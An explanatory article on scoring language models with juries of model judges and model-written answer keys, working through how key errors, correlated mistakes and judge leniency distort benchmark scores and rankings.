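# Scoring AI outputs with a jury of models and model-written answer keys

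## How a jury of models and a model-written key produce a score

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A short script can score answers that are letters or numbers, but a legal opinion or a design for a water treatment plant has to be read. Since 2023, another language model has often done the reading and scoring, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. In some benchmarks, a model also writes the answer key that the judge uses.

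The *candidate* is the model whose answers are scored. A *judge* is a language model that scores those answers, and a *jury* is a group of judges whose verdicts are combined by vote or average. The *answer key* is the reference answer, or list of criteria, that judges mark against. A *model-written key* is one that a language model wrote and no person has verified.

### Why models grade models

Early automatic scoring counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how poorly such counts work on open-ended text. Two sound law exam answers can reach the same result in different words, and paying lawyers to read thousands of them is expensive. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, therefore has three judge models, each from a different developer, read each essay.

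Much of the early evidence for the practice comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, and OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose between pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of the first-turn votes, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. That result concerns which of two replies a reader prefers. GPT-4 was a much worse judge of mathematics, and sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve on its own.

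GPT-4 was also costly, and there were signs that it favoured its own output. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They claimed that the panel matched human judgments better than GPT-4, showed less bias towards any one model, and cost seven to eight times less. They used human-written keys for their question-answering tests and left mathematics and reasoning to later work. A panel adds more when its members err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

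Answer keys also cost money. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark with 54 directories of test cases, of which people labelled 15. A model labelled the other 39, after being tuned until its scores came within 0.3 of the human scores on average. The paper's reason for using a model is that there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

### One exam question, from key to rank

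*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) uses models for every step. The benchmark spans 55 engineering subdomains, seven kinds of task and three levels of difficulty, for 1,155 combinations. Few people could grade professional-level answers in more than a handful of the subdomains.

For each combination, a script asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini for 50 questions with answers, 57,750 in all. To take an invented example, one question might ask for the largest bending moment in a 6-metre beam that rests freely on two supports and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. GPT-5 Mini would apply the textbook formula, load times length squared divided by eight, and its answer, "45 kN·m, at midspan", would become the key. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated the quality of a random tenth of the question-answer pairs. Naser and colleagues left validation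 by human experts to future work.

Next, a candidate answers the question. Suppose it writes "45 kN·m" and shows the calculation, but does not mention where along the beam the maximum occurs. Each of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 Mini from OpenAI and Mistral Small 3 from Mistral) receives the question, the key and the candidate's answer, and returns a mark from 1 to 5 with a short justification. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this step as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the verdict v depends on the question q, the reference r (here, the key) and the candidate's answer c. In the paper's account, an ideal judge follows the reference it receives, even if it would have answered differently.

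A candidate's score on a question is the mean of the three marks, so marks of 4, 5 and 5 give 4.67. Naser and colleagues scored seven candidates this way on more than 5,000 questions each, then ranked them by average score.

| Candidate | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.27 |
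| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.96 |

A reader can take two kinds of information from such a table. An *absolute score* is a score the reader takes as a quantity, such as "4.48 out of 5" or "82% correct". A *directional result* is one the reader trusts only for its order, for example that GPT-5 did better than Llama 3.1 8B by some unknown amount.

The judges differed in how strictly they marked. The average of all marks was 3.84. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.41 points below that average and Mistral Small 3 marked 0.29 above it, so using only Mistral Small 3 would give scores 0.70 points higher than using only Claude Haiku 4.5. That is more than the 0.67 points between GPT-5 and Mistral 7B, which is three places below it. The order of the candidates hardly depended on the judge, because each judge was about equally strict or lenient towards all seven. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests models on office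 work, found a similar pattern. Less capable judges gave higher marks, and capable judges agreed on which systems belong at the top and the bottom but ranked those in the middle differently.

A score can be statistically precise and still be inaccurate. Naser and colleagues report a very narrow 95% confidence interval for GPT-5, from 4.470 to 4.496. This interval shows how much the score might vary with the choice of questions. A new sample of questions with the same key writer and judges would probably give nearly the same score, even if a tenth of the keys were wrong.

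### Other ways to mark and to combine marks

The simplest mark is right or wrong. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) splits each reference answer into single assertions. Three judges vote 1 or 0 on whether the candidate's answer states each assertion, and the majority decides. The judges don't see the source document, because domain experts wrote and verified every assertion beforehand. Nobody has done that checking for a model-written key, so a judge who correctly compares an answer with the key can still give a wrong score.

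Graded scales allow partial credit, but they raise the question of what a "3" means. To fix the ends of the scale, *GPBam* has judges score three control answers for every case: the key itself, the key to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If judges gave the last of these a middling mark, a middling mark for a candidate answer would mean little.

In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often prefer whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ask twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 21 for seven candidates to 1,225 for fifty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews a trade-off in which pairwise comparison brings judges closer to human opinion but makes them give more weight to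 length and tone. To turn wins into a ranking, analysts commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each candidate a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at a/(a + b), where a and b are their strengths. A candidate of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. *Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, adds a reliability parameter for each judge and estimates it from the comparisons alone.

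A judge can also work without a key, using only the question and the answer. The software company Arize recommends this in its documentation for cases where no known-good answer exists. But a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that judging without a key is less reliable. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved the problem itself and then used its solution as a reference, it failed in only 3 of 20. So a model-written key can help even when the same model writes the key and judges the answers, apparently because the judge works out a solution before a candidate's mistake can mislead it.

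A rule then combines the judges' verdicts. If the votes are yes, yes and no, the answer passes under a majority rule, scores 0.67 under averaging, and fails under a veto rule, which accepts an answer only if every judge does. The choice of rule can change the results greatly. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety behaviour of modified models, three judges labelled about 280,000 answers and were unanimous on about 22% of them. A veto rule could have passed at most that 22%, while the majority rule the paper used could have passed more.

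In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) measured how vetoes affect the judging of model-written database queries, which can be checked by running them. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Each additional judge with a veto removed more wrong queries, but also more correct ones. A veto therefore suits a company that wants to keep bad code out and can send rejected code to a human. When the jury is used to estimate how often a candidate is right, a veto lowers the score as the jury grows.

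The judges' scores can also be combined in a weighted average. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each judge by its predicted likelihood of agreeing with human experts on a given text. The predictor must be trained on human marks.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a candidate answers 100 questions, and a careful human check finds 60 answers right and 40 wrong. A judge accepts 54 of the 60 right answers, so its *sensitivity*, the share of right answers it accepts, is 90%. It also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong answers, so its *false acceptance rate* is 30%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls these the true positive and false positive rates, and says that most evaluations either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it using rules of thumb.

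The judge in this example accepts 66 answers, so the judged score is 66%, while the true score is 60%. *Inflation* is the judged score minus the true score, here +6 points. It can also be negative. If a stronger candidate gave 90 right answers, the same judge would accept 81 of them and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 84% and an inflation of −6 points. The judge still ranks the stronger candidate first, although both scores are wrong.

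Simple agreement with humans is a poor guide to a judge's quality. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the human check on 90% of the stronger candidate's answers without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first candidate, judge and human agree on 54 right answers and 28 wrong ones, or 82%. The judge accepts 66% of answers and the human 60%, so two graders marking at random at those rates would agree 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 53% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.62. The judge that accepts everything gets zero. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their panel had a kappa of 0.906, compared with 0.841 for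 GPT-4. On HotpotQA, another question set, Haiku alone (0.873) did slightly better than the panel (0.867).

Rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the true order of four candidates is A, B, C, D and a jury ranks them A, C, B, D, the jury orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which is based on how far each candidate has moved, is 0.80 for the same lists. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports both, along with accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, but the jury's scores could still be inflated by any amount.

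The meaning of a Spearman correlation also depends on which rankings it compares. The correlations in the ERI study, between 0.70 and 0.80, compare the judges' rankings with one another. They show that the judges rank answers similarly, but this would also happen if all the judges followed the same faulty key.

### Where one model can enter twice

In the beam example, if GPT-5 Mini had used the formula for a beam with rigidly fixed ends, the answer in the key would have been 30 kN·m instead of 45.

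A candidate from the same lineage as the key writer may well make the same slip and receive full marks for it, while a candidate that answers correctly loses them. This is the overlap of key and candidate. When the key writer and a judge are related, the judge is less likely to notice that the key is wrong, so a check that might have caught the error is gone. Judge and candidate can overlap as well. That does damage even with a perfect key, since a judge may give 5 instead of 4 to an answer laid out the way it would have laid it out itself. (Training a judge on its own verdicts would add another route for the same habits.)

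In the ERI study, OpenAI's models included the one that wrote the answer key, one of the three judges and the top-ranked candidate. Anthropic and Mistral each supplied a judge and a candidate. Naser and colleagues reply that these models "share no training pipeline", and that errors in the key "affect all models equally" and so don't change the ranking. The first claim is hard to accept as it stands, because some of the models come from the same developer, and developers commonly reuse data and methods across their own models. The second holds only if no candidate shares the key's errors more than the others do, which can't be determined from the scores.

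None of this proves that GPT-5's score is inflated. GPT-5 may be the best of the seven, and a table produced this way would look the same in either case. Does the table show that GPT-5 deserves 4.48 out of 5, that it is better than Claude Sonnet 4, or only that the top three candidates are better than the bottom two?

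## How errors in a model-written key raise scores

No person has counted the wrong answers among the 57,750 keys that GPT-5 Mini wrote for the engineering benchmark of Naser and colleagues, but such a count exists for an older set of keys. MT-Bench, the question set on which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human readers, includes 40 mathematics and reasoning questions for which GPT-4 wrote keys. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 keys by hand and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. They call a key inconsistent if it reaches the right final answer through invalid reasoning, so fewer than 15 of the 40 may have a wrong final answer.

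A key writer that is no stronger than the candidates may fail on hard questions about as often as they do. A current model would probably do better on those 40 questions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but benchmark designers also pick harder questions for current candidates. Some errors are unrelated to difficulty. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English test items for which models had to write deliberately false answers. A length setting cut one model's answers off after a few words without an error message, and the damaged items produced a 32-point difference between the languages that looked statistically reliable.

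### What judges do with their own keys

To find out how much a bad key matters, Krumdick and colleagues needed questions with reliable keys. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations containing 160 questions on business and finance, each with a full worked answer. Writing and checking one question took about an hour. One question was how a two-year telephone lease with three payments affects a company's accounts for the first nine months, and the answer is an expense of $7,875.

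Six models gave 1,200 answers in total to these 160 questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose keys the researchers had corrected. Three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a single wrong step made an answer incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no verdict. GPT-4o did best on the finance questions, with 68.1% correct, and Gemma 2 2B did worst, with 35.0%.

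Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge marked the answers without a key, with a key it had written, and with the human key. Because the judges had also been candidates, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Own key, question it got right | Own key, question it got wrong | No key, question it got wrong | Human key, question it got wrong |
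|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

With its own key, GPT-4o agreed closely with the experts on questions it could answer (0.86) and hardly at all on questions it couldn't (0.16). The human key raised the second figure to 0.83, so the hard questions could be marked. On those questions, no judge did better with its own key than with none, although most of the differences are within the margins of error. When judges marked one answer at a time, using their own keys helped some of them a little, but kappa on the questions they had got wrong was still only 0.02 to 0.23, compared with 0.56 to 0.81 with human keys.

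This limits the earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 marked mathematics better after solving the problem first, since solving first helps if the solution is right. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, but Krumdick and colleagues also looked at these errors separately. On average, judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, and the difference was especially large when they had their own key or no key. Part of this difference may come from a preference for their own style, which a later section discusses, but errors shared by judge and candidate would also produce it.

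Who writes the key matters little if the key is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues compared the experts' keys with GPT-4o's keys that people had confirmed to be right. Kappa over all five judges was 0.69 with the experts' keys and 0.61 with GPT-4o's, and the margins of error overlap. They therefore recommend that people at least verify model-written keys, which should take less work than writing them.

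In another test, people deliberately edited the experts' answers so that the final answer was wrong but the style stayed the same. On the same questions, kappa was 0.21 with these keys, 0.46 without a key, and 0.50 with a key taken from a different question. A slightly wrong key was worse than an irrelevant one, apparently because judges noticed that the irrelevant one didn't apply.

The edited keys lowered scores because they made judges reject many correct answers and accept few incorrect ones. People had invented the errors in these keys, so a candidate had no particular reason to make the same ones. A candidate may be more likely to share errors that a model made, so flawed model-written keys could still inflate scores.

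The experiment slightly favors the human keys, because the markers were told to treat the human key as correct and the judge in the human-key condition read the same key. If the experts' checks had missed an error in it, the markers and the judge would have made the same mistake, and this would have counted as agreement in kappa.

### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Consider a judge that only compares the candidate's answer with the key and accepts it if the two match. Suppose also that every question has one right answer. There are four cases:

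| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate right** | match, accepted | no match, rejected |
| **Candidate wrong** | no match, rejected | accepted if both give the same wrong answer |

Let c be the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The candidate's judged score is then

score = P(candidate and key both right) + c × P(candidate and key both wrong)

Suppose a key is right on 80 of 100 questions, c is 0.6, and candidates A and B are right on 70 and 90 questions. Suppose also that a stronger solver gets right every question that a weaker one does. Then A's 70 right answers are all among the key's 80, and the key's 80 are all among B's 90.

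| Out of 100 questions | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate and key both right | 70 | 80 |
| Only the key right | 10 | 0 |
| Only the candidate right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 12 | 6 |
| **Judged score** | **82** | **86** |
| **True score** | **70** | **90** |

A gains 12 points for mistakes it shares with the key. B gains 6 points the same way but loses 10 on questions where it is right and the key is wrong, so its score is 4 points too low. Together, these errors shrink B's lead over A from 20 points to 4.

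Under this formula, a candidate that always gave the same answer as the key writer would score 100%, even though only 80% of its answers would be right. A perfect candidate would score 80%, which is less than A.

Now suppose A's mistakes are independent of the key's. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A's score is 56 + 0.6 × 6 = 59.6%, more than 10 points below its true 70%. The key is as bad as before, with one answer in five wrong, so a bad key alone doesn't inflate a score. Whether the score rises or falls depends on how often the candidate fails on the same questions as the key.

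That condition can be made exact. Subtracting the true score from the formula gives

inflation = c × P(both wrong) − P(candidate right, key wrong)

The right-hand side includes only questions with a wrong key. If the candidate also gets a share w of these questions wrong, inflation is positive when w is greater than 1/(1 + c). With c at 0.6, the candidate's score is inflated only if it misses more than 62.5% of them. A exceeds this threshold because it misses all of them, while B misses only half. If c were 1, meaning the candidate's wrong answers always matched the key's, the threshold would be 50%.

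Lowering c to 0 restores only part of the gap between A and B. At c = 0.4, A scores 78 and B scores 84. At c = 0, where the key and a candidate never give the same wrong answer, A gets its true score of 70, but B gets only 80 because it loses credit for the ten questions where it is right and the key is wrong. Half of the true gap is therefore lost even when no wrong answers are accepted.

Errors in the key do less harm when the key is more accurate than every candidate. If the key were right on 95 questions and the overlap were of the same kind, A would score 73 and B would score 93. Both scores would be 3 points too high, but the gap would stay at 20. The problem is greatest when the strongest candidates are more accurate than the model that wrote the key, which is likely whenever a benchmark built last year is used to test a model released this year.

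### How often models make the same mistake

The value of 0.6 for c comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The data from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. On the questions both models got wrong, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options.

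The data from a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is easy to explain because one is an extension of the other that can process images. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

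In a regression over all pairs, models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for the other factors. On HELM, the fitted agreement rate for two models of average accuracy from different developers is 60%. It rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average, while a shared developer adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate only from 40% to 45%, and a shared developer adds 7 points. Taking the key from another company's model may therefore lower c somewhat, but not to chance, and the models most likely to write keys are the accurate ones, which tend to agree more.

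Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If an exam writer has included a tempting wrong option, both people and models fall for it, and agreement above the chance rate is then weak evidence of how alike two models are. Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal, although some are closer to the truth and better models tend to choose those. Under the score formula, a wrong answer that matches a wrong key earns the mark whatever the reason for the match.

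Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring all the others. They did this with the most accurate model from each developer on HELM and from each base architecture on Hugging Face. This is the match-to-key judge from the formula, applied to real answers instead of invented ones. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own developer, a pattern which the discussion of family preference covers.

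The result also suggests that models' errors overlap. If models failed on unrelated questions, an 80% key with c at 0.6 would raise the scores only of candidates that are right less than 37.5% of the time, and a fairly good but weaker model would lose points, as A did in the second calculation. Kim and colleagues found that weaker models generally gained, so the real overlap seems closer to the first calculation, in which all models find the same questions hard, though it is probably less complete.

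It is less clear how far this applies to questions without options. A candidate that writes out its answer can be wrong in many more ways, which should make c smaller, but common slips lead to common wrong answers, like the 30 kN·m in the beam example. Kim and colleagues included one task in which 20 models rated how well a résumé fitted a job description on a scale from 1 to 10. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences for pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different developers. That figure may be too high, because a careless human rating would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

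### The same problem in medical testing

A similar problem arises in medicine, where researchers assess a new diagnostic test by comparing it with a reference standard, an established method whose results they treat as correct. The reference standard is often imperfect, and if both methods misdiagnose the same patients, the new test looks more accurate than it is.

Suppose that 100 of 200 people have an infection. A laboratory culture, the reference standard, detects 80 of the infections and misses the other 20, in people who carry few bacteria. A new rapid test detects 70, all among those 80. Neither method gives false positives. Measured against the culture, the rapid test appears to detect 70 of 80 infections, or 87.5%, but it actually detects 70 of 100, or 70%. The comparison counts the 20 infected people whom both methods miss as healthy people whom the test correctly identified.

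A better test finds 90 of the infections, including all 80 that the culture finds, but the other ten count as false alarms. Each test agrees with the culture on 190 of the 200 people, so both appear to be 95% accurate. That is the better test's true accuracy, but the other test's is only 85%.

The gap disappears here because a test result is either positive or negative. Two wrong results for the same patient are always the same, so c equals 1. The same holds for benchmark questions with yes-or-no answers. If the rapid test's misses were independent of the culture's, it would detect 56 of the culture's 80 patients, and its measured detection rate would be the true 70%. The 14 other infections it found would count as false alarms.

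Judges can also look too good in this way when researchers use a strong model's marks as the truth. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five judges' marks with those of human graders and, as a second standard, those of GPT-4.1. On a set of 2,780 answers, GPT-4o's marks had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the humans' and 0.76 with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer, but judges from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen series and Mistral also agreed more with GPT-4.1 than with people (for Mistral, the correlations were 0.69 with GPT-4.1 and 0.51 with people). One explanation is that the models share preferences or errors that people don't have. Another is that human graders are less consistent than GPT-4.1, and noise in a standard lowers every correlation with it. Both may well be true, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

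### When a judge overrules the key

A language model marking an answer against a key may also be influenced by the answer it would have produced itself. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing correct keys with wrong names or terms and telling 13 judges to mark against the key they were given. Each candidate answer matched either the original key or the false one.

Many judges failed to follow false keys. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o judged answers correctly according to the key in 98.5% of cases with the original keys, and in 49.8% with false keys drawn at random from other questions. It mostly erred by rejecting answers that agreed with the false key. Plausible false keys, which are closer to the mistakes a model would make when writing a key, caused a smaller drop, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5's results hardly changed with either kind of false key. On the same questions,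 with random false keys, the version of Qwen 3 30B that reasons before answering reached 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

The study counts this behaviour as a failure, but it partly protects a benchmark with unverified keys. Suppose the judge ignores the key and marks correctly on a share h of the questions with a wrong key. The inflation from the formula is then multiplied by (1 − h). If h is one half, A's score falls from 82 to 76 and B's rises from 86 to 88, so the gap between them recovers to 12 points.

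Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong keys. In a few cases, a judge flagged the key as wrong and accepted the correct answer. More often, a judge that accepted a correct answer had mistakenly treated it as matching the wrong key.

A judge can overrule a wrong key only if it can answer the question correctly itself. *Judging Against the Reference* tested a judge on questions it had answered wrongly, using its own wrong answer as the key. The judge followed the false key almost as reliably as the true one. When the key writer, the judge and the candidate all make the same error, the judge therefore marks the candidate's wrong answer as correct.

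Better judges don't solve this problem either. GPT-5 followed false keys in more than 95% of cases on all four question sets in the study. A benchmark designer wants this when people have verified the key, but when a model wrote the key and nobody checked it, a judge that follows it more closely passes more of the key's errors on to the scores.

### Marking without a key

Leaving out the key can also raise scores, since the judge then has to rely on its own idea of the right answer. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) compared judges with and without a key in three languages and found that those without one gave too much credit to incorrect answers. In some settings, adding the key reversed as many as 85% of the judges' verdicts, and on a sample that people had also marked, the changes generally moved towards the human verdicts.

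AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, an account of research at the National University of Singapore, gives figures for this kind of leniency. The judges in that study accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If a judge had a sensitivity of exactly 96% and a false acceptance rate of 75%, candidate A, with a true score of 70%, would receive 0.96 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 89.7%. Candidate B, with a true score of 90%, would receive 93.9%. The gap is again about 4 points, but this time both scores are too high, A's by almost 20 points.

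Graded marks have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single answers without a key and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most answers seeming strong when a judge sees them alone. Ratings also changed between runs, which makes it harder to compare candidates that differ only slightly.

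A judge with a correct key can instead score answers too low. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, a model judge marked GPT-4o's answers against official answers, and two of the researchers marked them as well. The humans accepted 72% of the answers and the judge 62.1%, which is 9.9 points lower. The judge wrongly accepted only 0.9% of all answers but wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because an answer was right but less specific than the official one.

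How much a key helps also depends on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers that a judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. On 500 pairs, judges reached 0.645 with neither a key nor background material, 0.852 with background material and 0.919 with a key. Part of the key's advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer largely repeats it. A text, however, has many good summaries, and the key is only one of them. When judging summaries, judges given a reference summary objected to more sentences that contained no error, although the increase was statistically clear under only one of the two scoring methods. The score formula assumes a single right answer, so it leaves out the further loss to candidates that are right in a way the key writer didn't think of.

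## What a jury adds when its members make the same mistakes

Benchmark designers who worry about one judge's mistakes usually add more judges. Naser and colleagues had three models mark every engineering answer, so that no single judge would decide a score. The extra judges help only if they don't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Why more judges should help

The mathematical case for juries goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one, and the voters err independently. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

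Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for larger juries gives:

| Number of independent judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
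|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

When judges are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge more likely to get it wrong. If each judge is right 70% of the time, nine who always give the same verdict are also right 70% of the time.

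### How many votes a jury is worth

Most real juries fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that such a jury is equivalent to. Pollsters need it because people from one neighbourhood tend to answer alike, so a pollster learns less from ten neighbours than from ten strangers.

To apply it to judges, write 1 when a judge is wrong on a question and 0 when it is right. Let v be the variance of one judge's errors and r the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. The average of k judges' errors then has the variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k, while the average of n independent judges' errors has the variance v / n. The two are equal when

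n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This n is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the jury. Nine judges count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1.

In the panel Kohli tested, r was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of the questions. With that error rate and correlation, a second judge is wrong on about 59% of the questions the first got wrong, but only 20% of those the first got right.

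Adding judges at the same correlation cannot raise n above 1/r, which is 2.56 here. Three judges count as 1.68 independent votes, five count as 1.95, and a hundred would count as 2.52. With nine judges, halving the correlation to 0.2 would raise n to about 3.5, which is more than adding ninety judges would achieve.

The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated. The correlations in the panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't make this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16 votes.

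### Nine judges and a hundred human labels

Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers. They were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main test was a natural-language inference task, in which each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the study treated their most common label as correct.

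By this standard, single judges were right on 64% to 72% of the pairs. The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0%, and Qwen3-32B alone was right on 71.8%.

Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns as the real ones but with independent votes. The label with the most votes was right about 94% of the time. With three labels, wrong votes can split, so four right votes may be enough to win. The study's other tests were a second set of sentence pairs, a set of short stories where the judge picks the likelier of two explanations, and RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

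| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if judges were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Explanations of stories | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Chatbot answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs in the main set, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them, or about one in eleven. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong in about one in 5,000 cases.

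Shared mistakes matter for tools that use disagreement as a warning sign. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an evaluation toolkit that reports the spread of the judges' scores so that users can spot contested answers. On the main set, such a warning would have been useful, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs that divided the judges. But it would have missed the 29 pairs on which all nine judges agreed on a wrong label.

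Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, though not always with the same label, and for 22 of these no label had the support of half the human annotators. A model that picks another label there may have read an ambiguous sentence differently. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

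Difficult questions can also make judges err together. To allow for this, the simulation grouped pairs by how much people disagreed about them, which accounted for only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. Questions that people find easy and models find hard would still count as unexplained overlap, but a benchmark that relies on the jury loses just as much accuracy on them.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The mean correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. A jury of the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result, and asking the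 judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes.

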